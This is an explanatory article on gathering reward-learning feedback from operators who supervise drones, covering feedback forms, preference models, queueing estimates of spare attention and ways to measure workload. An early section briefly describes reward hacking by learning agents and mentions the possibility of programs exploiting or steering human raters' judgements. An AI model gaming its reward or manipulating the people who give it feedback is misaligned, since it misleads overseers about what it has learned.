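# Collecting reward feedback from operators who are supervising autonomous systems

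## What does it mean to learn a reward from an operator on duty?

Supervisory control is work in which a person sets goals for automated systems, monitors them and steps in from time to time. People who run power stations and chemical plants do this work, and so do airline pilots for much of a flight. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the name to an analogy with managing staff, in which the supervisor gives general directives, the staff turn them into detailed actions, and the supervisor gets back a summary. They break the work into a cycle of five steps. The operator plans, instructs the computer, watches it carry out the instructions, intervenes where necessary, and learns from the experience to plan better next time.

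Reward learning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to pick actions) to collect more reward. Normally a designer has to write the formula that produces the reward. Reward learning replaces this formula with a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour by how well it matches what people want. Developers fit the model to human feedback, which can be a rating, a comparison, a correction, a takeover or a facial expression. An operator on duty gives this feedback between other tasks while the machines are running, whereas a paid annotator gives it at a desk with nothing else to attend to.

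### Four drones and one operator

Suppose an operator supervises four drones searching for a missing walker. The drones fly themselves, but sometimes one needs a decision, such as whether a warm patch on the infrared image is a person or a sheep, or whether to turn back now or finish the slope first. Across all four drones, these requests arrive every 40 seconds on average, and each takes the operator 24 seconds. In an hour, that makes 90 requests and 36 minutes of work, or a utilisation (the share of time the operator is busy) of 60%. It is hard to tell how much of the remaining 40% is really free, because requests arrive at irregular times. The developers also want the operator to judge how the drones search, for instance whether a drone should go over a ravine twice or press on, so that they can train a better policy.

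The figures are invented, but the arrangement is plausible. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, notes that US civil rules do not let one person control more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. It also describes a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials with communications offline and GPS unavailable. In 2026 the Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics Group said it had demonstrated one operator controlling several uncrewed aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*.

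The 90 requests an hour are the operator's task load, meaning the number and difficulty of the demands. Workload is the mental and physical effort this particular operator needs to meet them. Task load is the same for anyone at the console, but a veteran may have more attention to spare than a trainee at the end of a long shift. The developers can calculate exactly how much task load a new question adds, but they can't calculate its effect on workload from the same figures. Sheridan and Hennessy conjecture that a system feels more complex, and so more demanding, the more translations the operator has to make, such as from a signal to a symbol or from a rule to an action. If they are right, a question about a map the operator is already reading should require less effort than a question about two unfamiliar video clips, even if both take ten seconds.

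### Why not write the reward down?

A developer could try to write the reward as a formula. The drones might earn one point for each hectare they cover, minus a small penalty for battery use. A drone trained on this formula would score well by flying high and fast, even if its images were too coarse to show a person. This is called reward hacking, where a program maximises the reward that the designer specified but departs from what the designer meant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites real cases, including agents that pile up intermediate rewards without reaching the goal and agents that leave a game early to escape negative rewards. Adding terms to fix the formula is risky. Designers often add them because success is too rare for a program to learn from it alone, but the added terms tend to reward behaviour that merely accompanies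 success.

An older argument comes from control rooms. Sheridan and Hennessy report the belief at the time that a human supervisor was far better than any computer-based optimal controller in non-routine circumstances, partly because nobody could quantify the criteria for control in them. The comparison is over forty years old and automation has changed greatly since, but the reason behind it holds up better. An operator can see at once that a drone should leave its sector to look at a dropped rucksack, but would still struggle to say beforehand how many hectares of searching the detour is worth.

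Learning the reward does not remove the difficulty. Kaufmann and colleagues note an ongoing debate over whether a program may learn to exploit errors in human judgement, or to influence people towards feedback that is easier to satisfy. A reward model inherits the faults of the answers it is trained on, so the condition of the person answering matters a good deal.

### Forms of feedback

Operators can express a judgement in many ways. The table gives one example of each main form and the options a learning program must assume the operator was choosing between.

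| Form | Example with the search drones | Assumed options |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | The operator marks a finished pass over a ravine as good | Good or bad |
| Comparison | The operator says which of two search patterns is better | The two patterns |
| Correction | The operator drags a waypoint closer to a stream | Every shift the operator could have made |
| Demonstration | The operator flies one pass by hand | Every path the operator could have flown |
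| Stop | The operator halts a drone | Halting it or letting it carry on |
| Reaction | The operator frowns as a drone turns back | No fixed set; developers must first learn what a frown means |

In a takeover, the operator takes control from the system. This interrupts the system's behaviour, as a stop does, and the operator then usually supplies another.

The column of options comes from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), which showed that one theory can cover nearly all of these forms of feedback. The theory treats each piece of feedback as a choice, and maps every option onto a behaviour of the machine that a reward function can score. For example, pressing a drone's stop button maps onto "fly as far as this point, then stay put", and leaving the button alone maps onto whatever the drone was about to do. When the operator presses the button, the program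 has an ordinary comparison in which the operator preferred the first behaviour to the second.

Jeon and colleagues also warn that developers may get the options in an implicit choice wrong, because the program never observes them. If an operator halts a drone because a rescue helicopter needs the airspace, a program with no record of the helicopter will treat the stop as a judgment of how the drone was searching. Operators act for reasons like this all day, so their unprompted actions are easy to misinterpret, though collecting them takes little effort.

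The forms of feedback differ in how much they reveal about the reward. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how far each form narrows the range of reward functions that could still be true, using a small simulated decision problem and error-free feedback. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the range most and emergency stops least, because a demonstration implies a preference over many alternatives at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it more than corrections, demonstrations or stops did. Neither ranking accounts for how much of the operator's time each piece of feedback takes. Flying a pass by hand could occupy the operator for minutes while three other drones wait, whereas a stop takes no extra time if the operator would have pressed the button anyway.

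### From choices to a reward model

Comparisons have the simplest mathematics, and most of what follows for them carries over to the other forms. The standard model gives the probability that a person who looks at two behaviours, A and B, will say that A is better:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that the person has in mind for behaviours A and B. The exponential function, exp, turns any difference in reward into a positive number, so P always lies between 0 and 1. The rationality coefficient, β, measures how reliably the person's choices follow these rewards.

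Suppose the operator values a slow double pass over the ravine at 2 and a quick single pass at 1. With β = 1, the probability of choosing the double pass is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. It rises to about 95% with β = 3 and falls to 50% with β = 0. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the option with the higher reward approaches 100%, however small the difference.

Jeon and colleagues derive this curve by assuming that a person settles for a good enough option. If we know only how far, on average, the person's choices fall short of the best option, the curve is the description of those choices that assumes the least beyond that (the maximum-entropy distribution). The further they fall short, the lower β is. Haste, a misread map and indifference to the question all lower β, so it summarises the person's behaviour rather than their character.

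To fit a reward model, developers start with a function that has adjustable numbers, usually the weights of a neural network. For each recorded choice, they compute the probability that the model assigns to the option the person chose. They then adjust the weights to maximize the product of these probabilities, a procedure called maximum likelihood. For example, suppose the model has a single weight, w, for each extra pass over a ravine, and an operator choosing between one pass and two picks two passes seven times out of ten. With β = 1, the product is largest when the model's probability of choosing two passes equals the observed share of 0.7, which gives w = ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

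If the developers had assumed β = 0.5, the same ten answers would have given w ≈ 1.69, twice as much. The formula depends only on the product of β and the difference in reward, so choices alone cannot distinguish a careful operator with a mild preference from a sloppy operator with a strong one. Many developers avoid the issue by setting β to 1 for everyone, and the version of the formula in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues omits β. This convention causes problems only if reliability changes over a shift, as it may when the operator's workload rises.

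Jeon and colleagues describe another way to use an answer, which shows more directly how a low β reduces what the program learns. The program keeps a probability for every candidate reward and updates it by Bayes' rule after each choice. Suppose there are two candidates, starting at even odds. The double pass is better by 1 if the operator mainly wants thoroughness and worse by 1 if the operator mainly wants speed. When the operator picks the double pass, the probability of "thoroughness" rises from 50% to 73% if β = 1, but only to 55% if β = 0.2. The program learns far less in the second case, though the click takes the operator just as long. If β is really 0.2 but the program assumes 1, it will still move to 73% and be overconfident.

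The reward model then replaces the handwritten formula. The program trains its policy on the model's scores, the developers collect more feedback on the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. Kaufmann and colleagues stress that the program need not wait for each answer and that the person need not be present all the time. The mathematics does not require immediate answers, so designers have considerable freedom over when to ask.

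Some researchers think the choice model, which is a Boltzmann distribution, is too crude. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) object that it treats human error as unbiased noise and people as unchanging. They want models that vary with the person, the context and the time, including a user's energy and motivation. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) allow for this variation in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. In their formal description of feedback, each answer depends on a "feedback state" that may include what the person knows and how exhausted they are. Both papers are about what a model should contain, and neither measures operators at work, but a busy supervisor is a clear example of a person whose state changes.

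### Why ask this operator?

One advantage of asking the operator, rather than paying an annotator to watch recordings of the drones a week later, is that the operator knows the mission. The operator may know things the recordings don't show, such as that the walker is diabetic, so speed matters more than usual, or that his family expects him to have followed the stream. Lindner and El-Assady expect expertise to affect which situations people can judge and which kinds of feedback they can give reliably. They add that a novice with a good interface may still evaluate a task competently, so the operator's advantage probably shrinks for routine questions.

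The operator also sees the situation as it unfolds, which is decisive in some settings. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had people sort crates in a virtual workshop and judge whether a robot working alongside them kept enough distance. One purpose was to capture how safe the workers felt, which an outside annotator could only guess. A drone operator has less of an advantage over an annotator, because much of what reaches the console is video that the annotator could replay. The annotator would still miss the radio traffic, the weather report and the conversation in the room.

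The operator is also responsible for the outcome of the search, which gives them a reason to take the question seriously and some authority over what counts as a good search. But this responsibility may also bias their feedback. An operator who expects to be blamed for a crashed drone but not for a slow search has a motive to prefer overly cautious flying.

One reason not to ask an operator on duty for feedback is that they may not have seen enough to judge. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in a complex, partly autonomous system, and may be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even when the information is available. While the operator spends 24 seconds on a request from one drone, the other three fly unwatched, whereas an annotator can replay all four flights. Developers can also average out individual quirks by giving the same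 clip to ten annotators, but the mission has only one operator. The most serious objection is that answering takes attention away from the current mission, while the improved policy benefits later ones, so the missing walker gains little or nothing.

Evidence on the intended users is limited. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 publications from 2020 to 2025 in which robots learned from human feedback. Many were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants, and the larger studies did not recruit people representative of the intended users. The argument for asking operators is therefore based mostly on what they know, and it is strongest for questions that depend on the mission's purpose or circumstances. When a recording contains everything relevant, the annotator seems the better choice.

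### The two costs

Any scheme for questioning an operator on duty has to limit both harm to the mission and loss of feedback quality. Harm to the mission includes requests that wait longer, sightings that the operator misses, and poorer decisions about the drones. It can continue after the question is answered, since the operator has to refocus on the mission. Loss of feedback quality is how much less information an answer gives the learner than the same operator's answer would have given with time to think. Errors, bias or delay can cause this loss, which becomes apparent only later, when the reward model scores the wrong behaviour highly.

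Coroiu and colleagues treat giving feedback as a secondary task and describe a similar trade-off between human effort and the information it yields. However, effort is not quite the same as harm. An operator with spare capacity may work harder for a minute without harm, while a question that takes little effort can do damage if it covers the map at the wrong moment.

The operator can also trade mission performance against the quality of the answers, often without anyone noticing. If an operator clicks "A" within a second whenever a comparison appears, the mission log shows no harm, but the answers are worthless. Another operator might study every pair of search patterns carefully and give excellent answers while a drone hovers over a warm patch in the bracken that nobody has checked. A trial would need to record both mission performance and answer quality to detect both problems.

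## How much attention can a supervising operator spare?

Only part of the drone operator's idle 40% is available for questions, because the operator needs some of it to watch the map and to catch up when two drones need a decision at the same moment. Human-factors researchers have mostly studied how many machines one person can supervise, but their methods also show how much attention is left over for feedback.

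### Fan-out

Suppose that one drone can search for 136 seconds before it needs a decision, and that each decision takes the operator 24 seconds. The 136 seconds are the drone's neglect time (NT), the expected time a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The 24 seconds are the interaction time (IT), the time the operator needs to bring the machine back to that level. While one drone flies unattended, the operator can deal with others. The number of identical machines that fit into this cycle is the fan-out (FO):

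FO = NT / IT + 1

The fan-out here is 136/24 + 1, or about 6.7, so the operator could supervise six drones. Each drone takes up 24 seconds of a 160-second cycle, or 15% of the operator's time. Four drones therefore produce a utilisation of 60%, and the full fan-out of 6.7 would produce 100%, leaving no time for feedback.

The formula is optimistic. As Nehme and Cummings (2007) point out in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, it assumes the operator responds to every request instantly, never sits idle while a machine needs help, and always attends to the right machine.

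It also treats neglect time as a fixed property of the machine. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) reports an experiment that contradicts this. Twelve people, mostly students, sent teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots into a maze to fetch objects. They had to find a city on a map to pick up each object, and they lost any robot still in the maze after eight minutes. Larger teams collected more objects, but the gains levelled off at six robots, and teams of six or eight lost more robots than smaller teams, so the practical limit was between four and six.

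The formula's predictions depended on the size of the team that supplied the data. Measurements from teams of six or eight robots gave a fan-out in the right range, but those from smaller teams gave one that was too low. People with only two robots kept adjusting routes that would have been fine, which shortened the measured neglect times. Someone planning to collect feedback could likewise underestimate how much attention an operator can spare, because the log of an operator with little to do may show a lot of activity, some of it optional.

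### Time that machines spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that a realistic limit has to include the time machines spend waiting for the operator. They distinguished three kinds of waiting:

- **Interaction wait:** a drone hovers while the operator works out what it should do next.
- **Queue wait:** a drone hovers while the operator finishes with another drone.
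- **Wait from lost situation awareness:** a drone hovers because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

Interaction time already includes the interaction wait. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added only the other two, as a waiting time WT:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If a request in the drone search waits an average of 36 seconds, as calculated for the queue below, fan-out drops from 6.7 to 136/60 + 1, or about 3.3. By this measure, four drones are already too many, even before the developers ask the operator any questions. This estimate is probably too low. When Crandall and Cummings applied the revised formula to their maze data, its predictions were much more consistent than the original formula's, but they fell below the four to six robots that people could actually handle.

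Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulation where 12 people, nine of them cadets or serving officers, each supervised four armed drones attacking air defences. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that called for a change of plan and one with 13. The mean waits were 82 seconds for interaction, 35 seconds for queues and 264 seconds for lost awareness, when the operator had not noticed a problem. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

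They counted lost awareness only when a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing else. The biggest source of delay therefore occurred when a simple record of busy and idle periods would show the operator as free. A program that asks for feedback whenever the operator stops clicking could easily do so while a drone is circling unnoticed.

One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods in the schedule and suggested ways to relieve them. The people using it became fixated on these suggestions and kept adjusting the schedule whenever they had no other task. They lost track of the drones and then faced large queues late in the session. Only three people used each version, so this evidence is weak. Still, the suggestions resemble requests for feedback, since both are optional, always on the screen, and look like useful work.

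### The 70% and 40% limits

Researchers often express tolerable load as a range of utilisation, with performance falling above about 70% and below about 40%. These two figures are not equally well supported.

Part of the evidence for 70% comes from an experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles to urgent new targets while doing secondary tasks of varying complexity. They had 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. With 16, their performance was significantly worse on three separate measures, and so was their situation awareness. The experimenters concluded that 70% utilisation was a valid threshold for predicting this decline. Saephan and Sadler, in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, trace the same limit to two older works, Schmidt's 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' workload and Rouse's 1980 book on models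 of human–machine interaction. The similar figures from such different jobs are encouraging. But testing only three fleet sizes locates a threshold roughly, and there is no reason to expect performance to drop suddenly at exactly 70%.

Saephan and Sadler cite only the missile experiment for the lower limit of 40%, but the experiment's abstract mentions only the upper limit. Hart (2010) wrote in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* that researchers had reported steep drops in performance only for high workload. The 40% figure is therefore best treated as a conjecture.

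The term "busy" is also somewhat ambiguous. Hart's measure left out time spent monitoring, as many logs of clicks and open windows would. An operator who is 60% busy by that measure and watches the map for another 25% of the time has only 15% to spare.

NASA, where Saephan and Sadler work, is studying "m:N" operations, in which m remote pilots share responsibility for N aircraft. As of November 2024, five US companies were certified to deliver packages this way with small drones in limited areas. Saephan and Sadler's paper models one pilot who makes radio calls to air traffic control for 4 to 12 air taxis, using call lengths from an earlier simulation with 12 licensed pilots. In the model, calls alone keep the pilot busy 28% of the time with 4 aircraft and 80% with 12, and the mean wait before a call rises from 6 to 56 seconds. In one simulated half-hour with 12 aircraft, the pilot was busy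 with calls for eleven and a half minutes without a break.

With 6 to 10 aircraft, utilisation stays between 40% and 70%. Saephan and Sadler doubt that these limits carry over to m:N operations, and suggest that the ideal range may depend heavily on the application. They also mention a NASA working group's proposal that workload depends on how many exceptions need a human, rather than on the number of aircraft. If so, a feedback scheme that works well on a calm day may be too much for the same operator with the same aircraft in bad weather.

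An average across tasks can also hide which ones suffer. In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues had 15 active-duty drone pilots control one, three or five simulated aircraft. The pilots had to keep clear of other traffic, and got visual and audible alerts about it. They also had to circle over a series of targets for a set time, which they tracked themselves with an on-screen stopwatch. They avoided 99% of the scripted conflicts, and the number of aircraft made little difference. But they left aircraft circling for longer than necessary, by an average of 16 seconds with one aircraft, 76 with three and 214 with five. The pilots still completed more missions with five aircraft than with three, though they said about three was the most they could comfortably manage.

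Extra workload therefore seems to affect tasks without alarms first. A trial of feedback questions that measured only responses to alarms could miss harm, such as drones wasting minutes circling over finished targets.

### The drone search as a queue

Queueing theory gives a rough idea of how a stream of questions would affect the search. Nehme and Cummings describe how to treat the operator as a single server who handles requests one at a time while the others wait. Suppose the drone requests arrive at random and the time each takes follows an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. This is a case of the M/G/1 queue, where M stands for random ("memoryless") arrivals, G for a general distribution of service times, and 1 for one server.

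A new request first has to wait for the operator to finish the current task, if there is one. The average time this takes is

W₀ = ½ (λ_d E[S_d²] + λ_q E[S_q²])

Here λ is the number of arrivals per second, S is the time one item takes, and E[S²] is the average of its square. The subscript d stands for drone requests and q for queries, meaning requests for feedback. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 24 seconds, E[S²] is 2 × 24², or 1,152. With a drone request every 40 seconds and no queries, W₀ is therefore ½ × 1,152/40 = 14.4 seconds. The new request also has to wait for everything that was in the queue before it, which brings the mean wait to

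W = W₀ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the utilisation. With ρ = 0.60, this gives 14.4/0.4 = 36 seconds.

Now the developers add one query a minute, at random moments, and each takes exactly six seconds to answer. Utilisation rises to 0.70. Because the queries are short, W₀ rises only from 14.4 to 14.7 seconds. But the mean wait rises by more than a third, to 14.7/0.3 = 49 seconds, because the operator has less free time to clear a backlog.

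The obvious remedy is to let drone requests go first. If the operator always takes a waiting drone request before a waiting query, but finishes any query already begun, the two mean waits are

W_d = W₀ / (1 − ρ_d)

W_q = W₀ / ((1 − ρ_d)(1 − ρ))

where ρ_d = 0.60 is the utilisation from drone requests alone. Drone requests then wait about 37 seconds, almost as little as without any queries. The queries wait about 122 seconds, by which time the operator may have forgotten the search pattern in question.

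The calculation so far counts only the six seconds needed to answer each query, but people also need time to resume the main task after each one. If this resumption lag is 10 seconds, each query occupies the operator for 16 seconds, utilisation rises to 0.87, and W₀ rises to 16.5 seconds. In practice, the lag would depend on when the interruption occurs.

| Arrangement | Utilisation | Mean wait, drone requests | Mean wait, queries |
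|---|---|---|---|
| No queries | 60% | 36 s | – |
| One 6-second query a minute, first come first served | 70% | 49 s | 49 s |
| The same, drone requests first | 70% | 37 s | 122 s |
| With 10 s of recovery, first come first served | 87% | 124 s | 124 s |
| With 10 s of recovery, drone requests first | 87% | 41 s | 310 s |

The ten seconds an operator needs to recover from each query add more to the workload than the question itself. To stay at 70% utilisation, the developers can send 60 queries an hour if each takes 6 seconds, but only about 22 if each takes 16 seconds with recovery included. Giving drones priority keeps their wait down to 41 seconds, but the operator is still busy 87% of the time, well above the level at which the Navy experiment found problems.

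The model assumes that the operator notices every request at once, so it omits waiting caused by lost awareness, which was the largest kind of waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's data. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* describes an experiment with 74 participants in which waits caused by inefficient attention were longer when utilisation was higher. A simulation that included this relationship reproduced the data more accurately. The bottom rows of the table may therefore be too optimistic.

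Another simplification, by contrast, makes the formulas overestimate the wait. They assume that requests arrive at the same rate however many drones are already waiting, but a drone hovering until it gets an answer will not usually generate a second request. If each of the four drones can have only one request open at a time, the mean wait at the same 60% utilisation is about 15 seconds instead of 36.

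The wait also depends on how much service times vary. Saephan and Sadler used the formula for exponentially distributed service times, but the radio calls they measured varied much less in length than that. With the measured spread, the M/G/1 formula would put the wait for 12 air taxis at a little over 30 seconds, not 56. For all these reasons, the direction of the changes in the table is more reliable than the exact number of seconds.

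Queueing theory also suggests that sharing drones among operators would help. Saephan and Sadler note that a queueing model with several servers would suit a team of pilots. Suppose that two operators share eight drones and either can take any request. Each is still busy 60% of the time, but the mean wait falls from 36 seconds to 13.5, because a request waits only when both are busy. This assumes that each operator knows all eight drones well enough to step in without a briefing, which would be difficult.

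None of these calculations covers an operator who is also flying an aircraft. The US Air Force plans to have fighter pilots direct uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft from their own cockpits, starting with the F-22. At a conference on 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the service's top acquisition office, said that cognitive load is already overwhelming operators in general in real time. He warned that in connecting pilots to the new drones and all their sensors, "we risk drowning people in the data". Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports the remarks and adds that it isn't clear how many drones the Air Force expects one person to manage. Past proposals have ranged from three to eight per crewed fighter.

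Cropsey was arguing for simpler interfaces and gave no measurements, so we can't tell from his remarks how much attention such a pilot has left. But eight drones is more than most people in these experiments managed comfortably, and they were sitting at desks. Questions about how well a drone flew should probably wait until the pilot has landed.

### Operators with too little to do

Many supervisors have too little to do. Hart quotes a former attack pilot, by then flying Predator drones, who described 90% of the job as sheer boredom. A popular account of boredom relies on the Yerkes–Dodson law, which dates from 1908 and was originally about arousal. Later writers extended it to workload, with performance best at moderate load and worse on either side. If this holds for supervisors, a few questions an hour might help the mission by keeping a bored operator alert.

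Hart tested what happens at the low end of the curve. Thirty people each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours, searching for targets, tracking them and approving strikes on hostile ones. There were only four targets. The software prompted participants to review the plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. They sat three to a room with snacks, magazines and internet access, while cameras recorded what they paid attention to.

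The mission required operators to be busy just 1.87% of the time, but they were busy 11.4% of the time. This figure did not differ significantly between the three groups, even though one group had to review plans three times as often as another. Operators chose to do additional work, such as extra searches and changes of plan. Even so, they were distracted for 44% of the session and gave the screen their full attention for only 34%. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off.

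Performance did not collapse under the low workload, but it became less predictable. Hart compared the results with an earlier study on a busier version of the same simulation, in which utilisation ranged from 30% to 70%. Both the best and the worst scores came from the low-workload group. Hart concludes that the Yerkes–Dodson curve does not hold for this kind of work, but the data don't support so strong a claim. The earlier sessions lasted 10 minutes instead of four hours, so the studies differed in duration as well as workload. Hart also says that the design of the new experiment, taken alone, neither confirmed nor disconfirmed the curve.

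Hart proposes giving operators extra tasks when their workload is low, but did not test this. People who interacted more with the system found targets and destroyed hostile ones sooner, which gives the idea some support. However, they chose to interact more, so they may simply have been more conscientious, and assigning extra work to everyone else might not have the same effect. The automation also tracked targets less well the more people intervened. Feedback questions might satisfy the urge to do something without causing this problem, since answering one need not change the current plan. This is a guess, because the experiment did not include such questions.

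During the experiment, a simulated command centre occasionally sent chat messages similar to feedback questions, such as one asking how many targets the participant had found. People who were busier overall answered less accurately (a correlation of −0.50), and people whose missions required more work of them answered more slowly (a correlation of 0.50). This is surprising because participants were busy for only about a ninth of the time. Perhaps those who did more also had more to keep track of. Developers can't assume that a bored operator with plenty of time will answer quickly and carefully.

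The top performers' behavior suggests that returning to the mission often matters more than avoiding distraction. The winner gave the screen her full attention for 75% of the session. The runner-up spent nearly 40% of it arguing about politics with his back to the computer, but he checked his vehicles about 42 times an hour during the two-hour debate. His opponent filled the pauses with a project on her own laptop and was not among the top eight. These are only three people, but they point to a risk with feedback questions that arrive in long batches. Operators may go straight on to the next question, as the opponent turned to her laptop, instead of looking back at the map between questions as the runner-up would.

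## How can workload be measured while the operator works?

A drone operator who is busy 60% of the time on average may be idle now and overloaded in two minutes, so a program needs a current estimate of workload to time its questions well. The console's log of clicks and open requests provides only part of that estimate, because it doesn't show how much effort each click took or whether an idle operator has missed something. Researchers have tried to get the missing information by asking operators how busy they are, giving them a small extra task, recording signals from their bodies, and looking for patterns in their ordinary actions.

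### Asking the operator

The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, the person rates it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. Researchers combine the ratings into one score, and the original version gives more weight to the scales that the person considers most important for the task. Because the score is available only after the work is over, its main use in live systems is to train and check faster measures.

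Instantaneous self-assessment (ISA) is quicker. Every few minutes the operator gives a single rating, from 1 (little to do) to 5 (overloaded and not in control). Airbus used a similar method in prototype airliners, according to *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)*. An observer on board prompted the pilots to press one of four keys when their tasks changed, or about every three minutes.

Asking operators to rate their workload while they work can hurt their performance, even when the answer is a single digit. In *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload* (1996), instantaneous self-assessment (ISA) ratings agreed with ratings given after the task, with heart rate variability and with performance. But people did worse at their main task, tracking, during periods when they had to give ratings, whether they spoke them or pressed a key. Feedback questions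 usually take more thought, so they are likely to interfere with the operator's work too.

Ratings also depend on what people are willing to admit. In *Validation of Controller Workload Predictors at Conventional and Remote Towers*, Josefsson, Meyer and colleagues (2020) asked three Swedish air traffic controllers for an ISA rating every three minutes during simulations. Most ratings were 1 or 2. The traffic was not especially demanding, but the researchers also suspected that controllers gave low numbers to appear in control, or chose a reasonable number without thinking about its definition.

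A rating may also depend on what came just before it. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), people watched short clips of drone swarms, reported the colour of a drone that vanished, and rated their workload. The analysis treats each rating as partly relative to the size of the previous swarm. If that is right, a rating of 4 means something different after a quiet spell than after a rush. Matthews (2019) suggests that ratings may describe how operators see themselves, which is only loosely related to their brain activity or how they process the task.

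### Probing spare capacity

A secondary task can measure workload because people respond more slowly and miss more signals as the main task keeps them busier. The best-known example is the detection response task, a standard method in driving research. Every three to five seconds a small light comes on or a buzzer vibrates, and the driver presses a button. Each signal gives a new reading, but a drone operator would have to press the button about 900 times an hour.

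Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues, in *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*, tried a less demanding version with 15 people docking a simulated spacecraft. When the ring around a light changed colour, participants had to press the matching button, but only if the docking left them time. The researchers measured how long the ring stayed lit. They added a second light as a distractor so that participants couldn't do the task using only peripheral vision.

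On its own, this probe was a weak measure of workload. A slow response can come from tiredness as well as from a hard task. Using only the probe, the model predicted the workload rating to within one point on a ten-point scale in 56% of trials for people whose data it had not seen. Adding information about the task, such as its difficulty and the person's steering error, raised this to 71%. Adding facts about the person, such as hours of sleep and reaction speed, raised it to 75%.

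### Signals from the body

Body sensors require no action from the operator, though the operator may have to wear them. During mental effort, the pupils widen, the heartbeat becomes more regular, and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity in the brain through electrodes on the scalp. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the scalp to track blood oxygen in the outer layer of the brain. The table compares these signals with the other measures. Its delays are approximate and include the time needed to collect enough data.

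| Measure | Delay | Burden on the operator | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | Until the task ends | A questionnaire afterwards | Memory, self-image |
| ISA | Up to the gap between ratings, often minutes | A short interruption each time | Reluctance to admit strain, preceding load |
| Detection response task | Seconds, longer for a stable average | A continuous extra task | Tiredness, giving the probe too much or too little priority |
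| Pupil | About 30 seconds | Eye tracker and calibration | Light |
| Heart | A minute or more | Chest electrodes or strap | Movement, speech, stress |
| Skin | Seconds for a jolt, minutes for a trend | Electrodes, often on the fingers | Temperature, slow drift |
| EEG | Seconds | Electrode cap | Muscle activity, electrical interference |
| fNIRS | About 5 to 10 seconds | Headband or cap | Head movement, blood flow in the scalp |
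| Operator's own actions | Seconds to minutes | None | Changes in the task, skill, personal habits |

Some of these delays are biological, so faster computers won't remove them. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) describes trials in which each level of workload lasted five minutes, to give body signals time to respond to the change.

### Reading the operator's actions

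The least intrusive approach estimates workload from what operators already do. In *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, NASA researchers Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson tested this on a job similar to the drone search. They used data from ten pilots who each supervised 12 simulated delivery drones and had to reroute two or four of them when a temporary no-fly zone appeared. A program used records such as the number of route changes and the time until the first one to predict whether the pilot's rating on each NASA-TLX scale would fall in the upper or lower half.

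The predictions were right 76% of the time for effort, 75% for mental demand, 66% for temporal demand and 64% for frustration, where guessing would score about 50%. The time until the first new route helped predict all four. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers tried every combination of measures and reported the best, and they split the data at random, so the same pilot could appear in both the training and test data. Because of pandemic restrictions, the pilots also gave spoken orders to a researcher who worked the console. The program predicted ratings for whole 15-minute trials, so its predictions don't show when during a trial the pilot had a minute to spare.

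A webcam gives more frequent readings. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*, Sale, Stolar and colleagues (2026) filmed 72 people doing four tasks at once, at three levels of difficulty. A program that used head, eye and mouth movements identified the difficulty level correctly 85% of the time, compared with 55% for a program that used task performance. Performance was a poor measure of workload partly because people got better at some tasks, such as answering radio calls, as the load rose.

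However, some of the movements reflected the task more than the effort. Mouths opened wider under high load, probably because there were more calls to answer, and eyes moved up and down more because of where the displays were. A drone operator who works in silence with a different screen layout would show neither pattern, even when overloaded.

### New people and new tasks

The 85% accuracy is for people whose movements were in the program's training data. On new people, accuracy fell to 43%, compared with 33% for guessing. Training a separate model for each person on two minutes of data per workload level gave 50%, and more data raised this to 73%. Operators could provide this data during their own training sessions, but two minutes per level is not enough.

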